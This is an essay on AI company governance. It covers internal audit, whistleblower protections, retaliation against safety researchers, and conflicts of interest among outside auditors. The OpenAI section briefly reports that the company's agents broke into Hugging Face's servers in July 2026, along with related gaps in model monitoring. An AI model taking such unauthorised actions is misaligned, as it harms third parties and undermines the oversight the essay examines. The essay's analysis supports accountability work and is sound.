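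Much of this research concerns fairness and transparency in ordinary products. Frontier developers may handle warnings about catastrophic risks differently, but outsiders can't easily tell. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no formal process for internal use. If so, an employee who finds a fault in an internal model may have no scheduled decision at which to raise it.

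### Lawyers and the written record: the Meta allegations

A report that calls a product dangerous can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have a reason to care how employees describe a problem. This worry deterred O'Neil's clients from outside audits, and it applies equally to research by a company's own staff.

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that four current and former Meta employees had given documents to Congress and alleged that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said that company lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. The lawyers allegedly suggested that researchers involve them in such work so that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court, might cover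 it. They also allegedly suggested that researchers describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

Two researchers said that when they visited a family in Germany, a teenage boy told them that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. The researchers said their boss ordered the recording and all written records of the claim deleted.

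Meta said that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

Meta could have approved many studies even if, as alleged, its lawyers influenced what researchers could study and write. The privacy rules might explain why Meta would delete a recording, but they don't explain as well why nobody could keep an anonymous note of the danger. However, documents selected by critics can't show how Meta handled most of its research. To settle the question, an investigator would need to see what the lawyers changed between the researchers' drafts and the final reports.

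### Twitter's image-cropping audit

Twitter's 2021 audit of its image-cropping software is a rare public example of an internal finding followed by a change to the product. From 2018, Twitter used a model to predict which part of a photo people would look at first, and centred the preview there. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the model seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias. It had run 200 comparisons for each pair of demographic groups.

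That was too few comparisons to detect a small bias reliably. Suppose the model chose the white face 54 per cent of the time. A test with 200 comparisons would have only about a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference from an even split at the usual 5 per cent level.

Three employees, two of them from Twitter's machine learning ethics team, then ran a larger audit. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the algorithm favoured women over men by 8 per cent, white people over Black people by 4 per cent, and white women over Black women by 7 per cent, measured as differences from an even split. Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies instead of their faces, but the audit found no significant pattern of this.

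Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, explained how Twitter's cropping software could amplify small differences in scores. It centred the crop on the highest-scoring point, so a face that scored only slightly higher than another was the one shown in the preview. They also argued that equal results for every group wouldn't solve the problem, because users would still have no control over how their pictures appeared. They recommended that Twitter stop cropping images this way.

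In March 2021 Twitter began testing a display that showed standard photos in full in its phone apps. Users liked it, and by May the company had released it to everyone and published the audit and its code.

The auditors had several advantages. Users had already made the problem public, no product launch depended on the result, and Twitter had a popular alternative. The company had also said in 2020 that it wanted to rely less on automated cropping, so the audit may have strengthened a decision managers were already inclined to make.

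Despite this success, Twitter let the entire ethics team go in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk took over, VentureBeat reported. According to Fortune (2023), former employees said the team had been working on important new research into political bias.

### An audit function that reports to the board

Large companies, especially in finance, have a standard way to get bad news past the managers responsible for it, called the three lines model. The people who build and run a product are the first line and own its risks. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line. They advise the product teams and challenge their decisions. Internal audit is the third line, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. Most of the ethics staff in the interview studies had no reporting line to the board, so their findings went to the managers whose plans those findings might disrupt.

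The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, sets standards meant to protect internal audit. Under these standards, the board approves the audit plan and budget and authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit (the chief audit executive). A product manager therefore can't narrow an audit alone, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to dismiss the head of internal audit or cut the audit budget without the board's approval.

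*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines four choices a developer would have to make.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model; surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who can approve a release | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest. Governance audits stay current longer but can miss technical failures. |
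| Who does the work | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the company and keep secrets inside it. An outside firm may look more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may want to sell the company other services. |
| How often | Yearly; every three or six months; when a problem arises; continuously | Frequent audits catch changes sooner but take up more staff time. |
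| What auditors can see | Policies; internal reports; interviews and incident records; code, logs and test results | Technical access improves the evidence but increases the security risk. |

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. The company could then let only its own staff see its most sensitive material. It would have to be careful about moving people from its safety team into audit, since they might check controls they had helped design.

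A yearly audit is normal in other industries but may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model release every 110 days, which means a company would release three more models before the next audit. They suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, with extra reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. A focused review could take six to eight weeks.

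They also warn against auditing governance alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a known weakness in its software. An auditor who checked only the documents could have missed it.

By 2025, many AI companies had promised little in writing about internal audit or about giving anyone a formal role in challenging management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft had the highest score at 50 per cent. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but seven scored 10 per cent or less on giving anyone a formal role in challenging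 management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice.

### When the board also wants to launch

Even if a chief auditor whom management can't dismiss brings the safety employee's finding to the board, the directors can read the report and approve the launch anyway. They may own shares in the company, worry about the same competitors as management and want the same release date. Internal audit has no veto under the three lines model, and a chief auditor who approved launches would later have to audit their own decisions.

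The reporting line would still have some value. A manager couldn't hide the finding or describe it to the board as a minor bug, and the directors couldn't later claim that nobody had told them, which can matter in court. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the central claims to proceed, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. The parties settled for $237.5 million. The threat of such a lawsuit gives directors a reason to ask for safety reports and act on them, but it could also give them a reason to prefer a chief auditor who writes mild ones.

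A board can use its control of the audit plan and budget to keep auditors away from awkward subjects, so the protections depend on the directors who enforce them. Some developers have added further oversight. Stelling and colleagues report that a committee of OpenAI's board can review safety decisions and that the board can reverse them. Anthropic sends its safety reports to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and consults it on changes to its safety policy. But these rights alone don't allow the trust to stop a release.

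Owners, investors and employees can also overpower a board. When Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he removed its directors and became the only one. After that, a rule requiring the board's consent to cut the ethics team would have required only Musk's consent. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after investors and most employees demanded it. The board had not cited a safety finding, but the episode showed how hard it can be for directors to enforce an unpopular decision, even when they have the formal power to make it.

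## Retaliation against employees and the laws that protect them

An employee who can't persuade her managers or the board can take a finding outside the company, to a regulator, a journalist or an evaluator. She then risks retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern or publishing a finding. Several laws forbid some forms of retaliation, but their protection depends on what kind of danger she reports and whom she tells.

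### How companies can silence employees

Dismissal ends an employee's salary and, if she holds a work visa, may force her to leave the country. At a frontier developer, she may lose even more in shares, which make up much of her pay. Shares usually vest, or become hers, over several years, so if the company dismisses her partway through, she loses those that haven't vested. Even after shares vest, staff of a private company can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale, and some contracts have let a company cancel the shares of people who had left.

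Contracts can deter employees from speaking out in the first place. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal what they learned at work, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public facts. If employees have also promised not to mention the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether they are silent because they have no complaints or because they agreed not to voice them.

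A company can also keep paying an employee but cut her off from documents, logs and meetings. Access is an internal auditor's main advantage over an outsider, and without it she can't do her job. Losing access also makes a later lawsuit harder, because she can no longer reach the company emails that might show why it acted.

Damage to an employee's reputation can last longer than other forms of retaliation. If a company announces that it dismissed her for mishandling secrets, other AI companies have a reason not to hire her, and she can't easily defend herself if the company doesn't say what she did. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute at OpenAI that began in January 2026. A senior safety executive had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, and within weeks OpenAI dismissed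 her. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing looks suspicious, but people outside the dispute can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed her for her objections or for discrimination.

### Earlier cases at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its employees' names, because it thought the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

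Mitchell criticised the decision. In January 2021 Google locked her out of her accounts, and in February it dismissed her, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News outlets reported that she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google later promised new procedures for sensitive departures and changes to its review of research papers, but kept control of both.

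A dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release past employees from such agreements, as Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported. By August 2024, according to CapEdge, Sam Altman said the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

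In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks the signatories feared were still legal. They asked for an anonymous way to report risks to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, though a company-run hotline is of little use to an employee who distrusts the company.

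Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Five senators then asked Altman whether the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the open letter, credited OpenAI with changing its policy but warned that staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages. His concern was reasonable, because the change protected departing employees' shares without limiting the company's grounds for dismissing them.

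OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by thezvi, includes his account. Aschenbrenner said the main official reason was a leak, which referred to a brainstorming memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which the team had already said publicly. OpenAI also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the memo to.

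Mitchell and Aschenbrenner both lost their jobs over how they had handled information. The charges may have been true, since people who investigate problems and talk to outsiders handle more sensitive material than most of their colleagues and so have more chances to break the rules. For the same reason, a company looking for an excuse to fire them will often find one.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

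The dismissals followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee working as a METR contractor. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July.

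Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

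#### The letter and the three accounts

A week later, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported, the three published a four-page letter addressed to several of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, among them its Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

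On 1 September, the technology news site The Information had published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. The three denied leaking their worries about monitoring the model or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

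Each of them also posted their own account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. The company's head of safety said they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department never finished doing so. She told colleagues they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

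Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In the letter, the three wrote that he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

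#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't say publicly what each person had done, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

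Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) identified the expert as Greenblatt. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

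Another OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and has pleaded not guilty. The arrest came more than a week after the first reports of the dismissals, though Free Press Journal places it before them. The case shows why OpenAI might worry about spies, but it is not evidence about the three people who were dismissed.

#### What is established and what is disputed

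OpenAI and the three researchers agree that the company dismissed them and accuses them of breaking rules on sensitive information. Nobody seems to dispute that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and why OpenAI really dismissed them.

| Disputed point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Records that might settle it |
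|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI dismissed him for how he did his job | No public link between the dismissals and METR | His instructions, and METR's copies of his messages |
| The executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it | No public details | The request to IT and the log of what she opened |
| Balesni's shared materials | He took out sensitive details first | The three broke clear policies | The original and edited documents |
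| The Signal chats | Nobody shared confidential information | Reportedly suspected a leak of model designs | Any surviving messages, and testimony from Greenblatt |

The Signal chats may be the hardest to judge. Leakers often set messages to disappear, but many other people do so out of habit. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the employees can prove what they contained. A message to Greenblatt might or might not have been part of Korbak's job, because Greenblatt worked both on METR's investigation and at a separate safety group. METR's investigators must have received some nonpublic information, so when the researchers deny sharing secrets outside the company, they presumably mean without permission. It is therefore important to know exactly what OpenAI had permitted.

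Both sides could be partly right. An employee may break a rule that managers usually ignore, and they may enforce it only because the employee has become inconvenient. An investigator could test this by checking whether OpenAI had dismissed others for similar breaches. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public, including their privacy, but those reasons don't explain why it would refuse to give an employee the charges in writing, if Korbak's account is accurate.

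On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. Constantin reports that they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They gave him until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions.

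The letter also described an earlier warning, reported by the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left out the warning when it wrote to Casar on 31 August in answer to an earlier letter. Constantin's report doesn't identify either employee as one of the three whom OpenAI dismissed. If the account is correct, it is a serious example of the problem that the interview studies describe, in which companies put a launch date ahead of an internal finding.

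On the same day, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay of the breach. This is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a new incident because engineers can build the monitor with the old breach in mind. The result also suggests that the employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

### What it costs to speak

Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity, about as much as Kokotajlo risked, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of losing it if she speaks out. Legal protection would have to offset an expected loss of 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000.

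Now suppose the law lets her sue, she would win 40 per cent of the time, and winning would restore half her loss. Her expected recovery is 0.3 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $120,000, so her expected cost falls only from $600,000 to $480,000.

The expected loss from retaliation is *pL*(1 − *sr*), where *p* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is the loss before any remedy, *s* is the chance that the remedy succeeds and *r* is the share of the loss that it restores. The probabilities below are invented, but they show which changes affect this expected loss most.

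| Situation | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 30% chance of retaliation, no remedy | $600,000 |
| She wins 40% of the time and recovers half | $480,000 |
| She wins 80% of the time and recovers half | $360,000 |
| She wins 40% of the time and recovers everything | $360,000 |
| She wins 80% of the time and recovers everything | $120,000 |
| No remedy, but the chance of retaliation falls to 10% | $200,000 |

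An employee who sues for retaliation will often lose if she has to prove what her managers were thinking, because they have the evidence. American financial whistleblowers have a lighter burden of proof. They must show that their report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law passed after the Enron fraud, doesn't also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

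Delay makes winning worth less. If the case takes three years and she discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the $1 million award is worth about $751,000 to her now, and her expected cost rises from $480,000 to about $510,000. If she must also pay $200,000 in legal fees she can't recover, her expected cost rises to about $570,000. The right to sue would then be worth only $30,000 to her when she decides whether to speak.

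Interim reinstatement can help with this. A court or agency orders the company to take her back, or at least keep paying her, until it decides the case. Her salary and vesting continue, and the company has less to gain from dragging out the dispute or from dismissing her in the first place. Deterring retaliation may be the biggest benefit, because cutting its chance from 30 to 24 per cent is worth as much to her as the entire original remedy.

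An employer who suspects an employee of leaking will object to restoring her access, and the objection is reasonable while nobody knows who is right. The court could order the company to continue her pay and vesting but let it keep her away from sensitive systems until the hearing. That would protect her income but not her ability to keep checking the company's models.

Expected cost also understates the risk for someone whose savings are mostly in shares. Suppose she has $2.5 million in total and each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally (economists call this logarithmic utility). A 30 per cent chance of losing $2 million would then be as bad for her as losing about $957,000 for certain. She bears this cost alone, though her warning mostly benefits other people.

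### What the law protects

An employee might learn that her company's monitoring would miss dangerous behaviour by its newest model. If the company has broken no law, and she tells a contracted evaluator, who understands the problem, instead of a regulator, can the company lawfully punish her?

In most of the United States, a company can probably retaliate legally against an employee who warns an independent evaluator about a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. New York's law also covers dangers to public health or safety, but it protects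 reports to a supervisor or a public body, and an independent evaluator is usually neither. Federal trade secret law wouldn't protect the employee either, because it gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026, and its whistleblower part is narrow in three ways.

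California's AI law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a dangerous fault isn't covered, although she may be the first to see it. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

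The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The chatbot that occasionally recommends a lethal dose would fall outside this definition because, although it could kill hundreds of people over a year, each death would be a separate incident.

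To be protected, she must also tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so this part of SB 53 doesn't protect the employee in the example for telling the evaluator, even if the danger is catastrophic. If Korbak or Balesni warned their managers about a catastrophic risk, the law might protect that warning, but it probably wouldn't protect their conversations with METR.

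Coverage is limited, but employees who are covered have stronger protection. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She can ask a court for an order that applies while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would scare other employees out of reporting. If she wins, the developer may have to pay her legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

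#### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced this bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but it was still not law when they wrote in August. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

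The bill would protect a private employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The lethal chatbot and the gap in monitoring could both qualify. They give the example of someone at OpenAI who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. The bill would probably protect her, though current law might not.

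The bill also requires only a reasonable belief in the danger, so an employee who made an honest mistake would still be protected. It would stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. She could win her job back and twice her lost wages, although someone paid mostly in shares would still need other damages to recover most of her losses. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors.

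It is less clear whether the bill would protect an employee's conversation with an evaluator. As introduced, it covers reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and reports inside the company to a supervisor or to another person "working for the employer" who seems to have authority to investigate. An employee could argue that METR was working for OpenAI when it investigated the breach at the company's request. OpenAI could answer that METR was working for itself. That argument would have the odd result of weakening an employee's claim when the evaluator was more independent. Congress could avoid this by naming contracted evaluators as protected recipients of reports.

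#### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations. The directive covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees. It also treats conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it isn't strictly illegal.

The AI Act also reduces the number of dangers that break no law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that knowingly leaves a large gap in its monitoring may be breaking the Act. An employee who reports the gap needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the directive's scope. The directive would still not protect her if she reported a danger unrelated to the Act's duties.

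An employee can report through the company's internal channel or to a public authority. She can also go public if neither the company nor the authority has acted in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if she has good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up by the authority. Telling an evaluator in private normally counts as none of these. However, the directive lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal channel. If a developer gave its evaluator that role, which an ordinary testing contract doesn't do, telling the evaluator would count as an internal report.

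Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to justify what it did. This spares her from having to prove the employer's motive. Member states must also make interim relief available. She gets these protections only if she reported to a recipient the law recognizes.

| Law | Protects warnings about a danger that breaks no law? | Protects telling a contracted evaluator? |
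|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only catastrophic dangers of listed kinds | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if substantial and specific | Uncertain |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel, or in unusual cases |

### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have strong reasons to control what their staff tell outsiders. Developers limit auditors' access to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and the same concerns apply to what employees disclose. A detailed account of a weakness in the monitoring system could also help an attacker exploit it before engineers repair it.

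Managers also have reasons not to let employees decide alone what is safe to share. An employee may know about a fault but not that another team has nearly finished repairing it. She may try to remove all sensitive details but miss one that a competitor would recognise. If any safety warning protected an employee from dismissal, someone who expected to lose her job for another reason could issue a warning to protect herself.

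These arguments justify rules on secrets, but not a promise never to criticise the company. They also don't explain why the law should treat an evaluator like any other outsider. The developer has already chosen the evaluator, shown it non-public material and usually made it sign a confidentiality agreement. A warning to the evaluator therefore creates much less risk than a warning to a newspaper. The law could limit protection to information the employee reasonably needs to explain the danger, which would exclude model weights, customer data and most code.

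The burden-of-proof rules already deal with the employee who invents a warning to save her job. If a company can prove that she broke a clear rule and that it dismisses other people for the same thing, it should win. OpenAI would probably win under this test if its evidence against the three researchers is as strong as the company says. A company with vague rules would have a weaker case, but it can fix that by writing clearer ones.

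An employee could go to a regulator instead of an evaluator, and the law already protects more of those reports. However, experts quoted by Common Dreams found no agency in the United States with both the authority and the expertise to investigate. An evaluator who has already studied the company's systems could tell the employee within a day whether the danger was real, which might also prevent a mistaken public alarm.

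The objection that worries me least in principle may be the hardest in practice.

 

Developers mostly let evaluators in voluntarily, so a company that fears conversations between evaluators and its employees can invite fewer evaluators, or allow the conversations only when a lawyer is present. Laws that require audits could stop companies from inviting fewer evaluators, but would not necessarily stop them from requiring a lawyer. A developer and an evaluator can reduce the problem now by writing into their contract which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and that the company will give written reasons before it punishes anyone for sharing it. Employees would need the right to enforce that promise themselves, because an evaluator who wants another contract may not want to sue on their behalf.

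## How payment, selection and continued access compromise outside auditors

A company can't dismiss an outside auditor as it can an employee, but it can decline to work with the auditor again. An auditor can depend on the company it judges in four ways: the company may choose the auditor, pay it, set the scope of the audit and decide whether it gets access next time. A single contract often covers all four, but a remedy for one may leave the others in place. For example, if a charity paid for an audit of a medical chatbot, the company could still leave medicine off the list of topics to test.

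### Choosing and paying the auditor

Car owners who can choose their vehicle inspectors tend to pick lenient ones, according to research that Raji and colleagues collected from many industries. Owners were also less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had given their car an unfavourable report. This lowers standards even without bribes, because strict stations lose customers to lenient ones. Researchers have found similar patterns among credit rating agencies, supply-chain auditors and accountants.

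AI developers can shop around in the same way. Unlike drivers, they can also skip the inspection where no law requires an audit, as O'Neil's lost clients did.

Other industries also let audited companies select and pay their third-party auditors, but in the schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, those auditors always needed accreditation. Voluntary AI audits often lack that safeguard. Raji and colleagues warn that such an audit may amount to a first-party audit when the company controls all four of the choice of auditor, payment, scope and access. Removing one of these controls might help, but they caution that the effects may interact. For example, more access may help little if the auditor isn't free to report what it finds.

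A company may also pay its auditor more for other services than for the audit. Before Enron collapsed, it bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen. Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Car testing stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. But a study of expert reports on company takeovers found that the hope of selling other services didn't lower the reports' quality.

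### Setting the scope: the HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, O'Neil's firm, to audit some of its products. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. Raji and colleagues add that ORCAA reviewed the documentation of one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models.

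HireVue defended this scope in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), saying it had worked with ORCAA to choose "a representative use case" that overlapped substantially with what most candidates experienced. Auditors in every field work from samples, and this one may have been representative. But an outsider can't confirm that without seeing what the sample was drawn from, and here the audited company helped to pick it.

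HireVue also controlled how the public learned of the results. Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue's announcement, *Industry leadership*, put the audit results and a decision to drop visual analysis from new assessments under one headline. The text described the two as separate, and the audit report recorded that HireVue had already decided to begin phasing out facial analysis, but a hurried reader might have thought that the audit led to the decision.

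ORCAA's report did pass on a concern that the facial analysis might work differently for people with head or face coverings and send more of their applications to human review. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, praised ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" to The Markup and blamed HireVue for turning it into "marketing collateral". Ryan Carrier was harsher, dismissing the HireVue and Pymetrics reports as "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Both critics stood to gain from stricter rules, since Arthur sold bias monitoring and Carrier's organisation, ForHumanity, had launched a certification course for auditors. Still, they identified a danger that an honest auditor can't remove alone. Even if ORCAA wrote an accurate report about a narrow question, HireVue could use it to reassure people about a broader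 one.

### What honesty costs an auditor

A simple model can estimate an auditor's financial incentive to soften a report. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects the work to continue indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth $1 million ÷ 0.1, or $10 million, today. If an adverse report brings a 40 per cent chance of losing the client, reporting honestly costs the auditor an expected $4 million.

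The auditor could soften the report instead. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent and the penalty in fines, lawsuits and lost business is $20 million, the expected cost of softening is only $1 million, and a purely selfish auditor would do it. If the chance of getting caught rises to 25 per cent, the expected cost becomes $5 million, and the same auditor would do better to report honestly.

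In general, an auditor is better off financially by reporting honestly when *dP* > *qF*/*r*. Here *d* is the chance of detection, *P* the penalty, *q* the chance that an adverse report loses the client, *F* the yearly income from that client and *r* the discount rate. With the figures above, the two sides are equal when the chance of detection is 20 per cent. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

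| Situation | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty for softening | Detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $4 million | $1 million | Over 20% |
| An adverse report brings only a 5% chance of losing the client | $500,000 | $1 million | Over 2.5% |
| The auditor must leave after three more years | About $1 million | $1 million | About 5% |
| The auditor also earns $3 million a year from the client for consulting | $16 million | $1 million | Over 80% |
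| The auditor has only $5 million to lose | $4 million | $250,000 | Over 80% |

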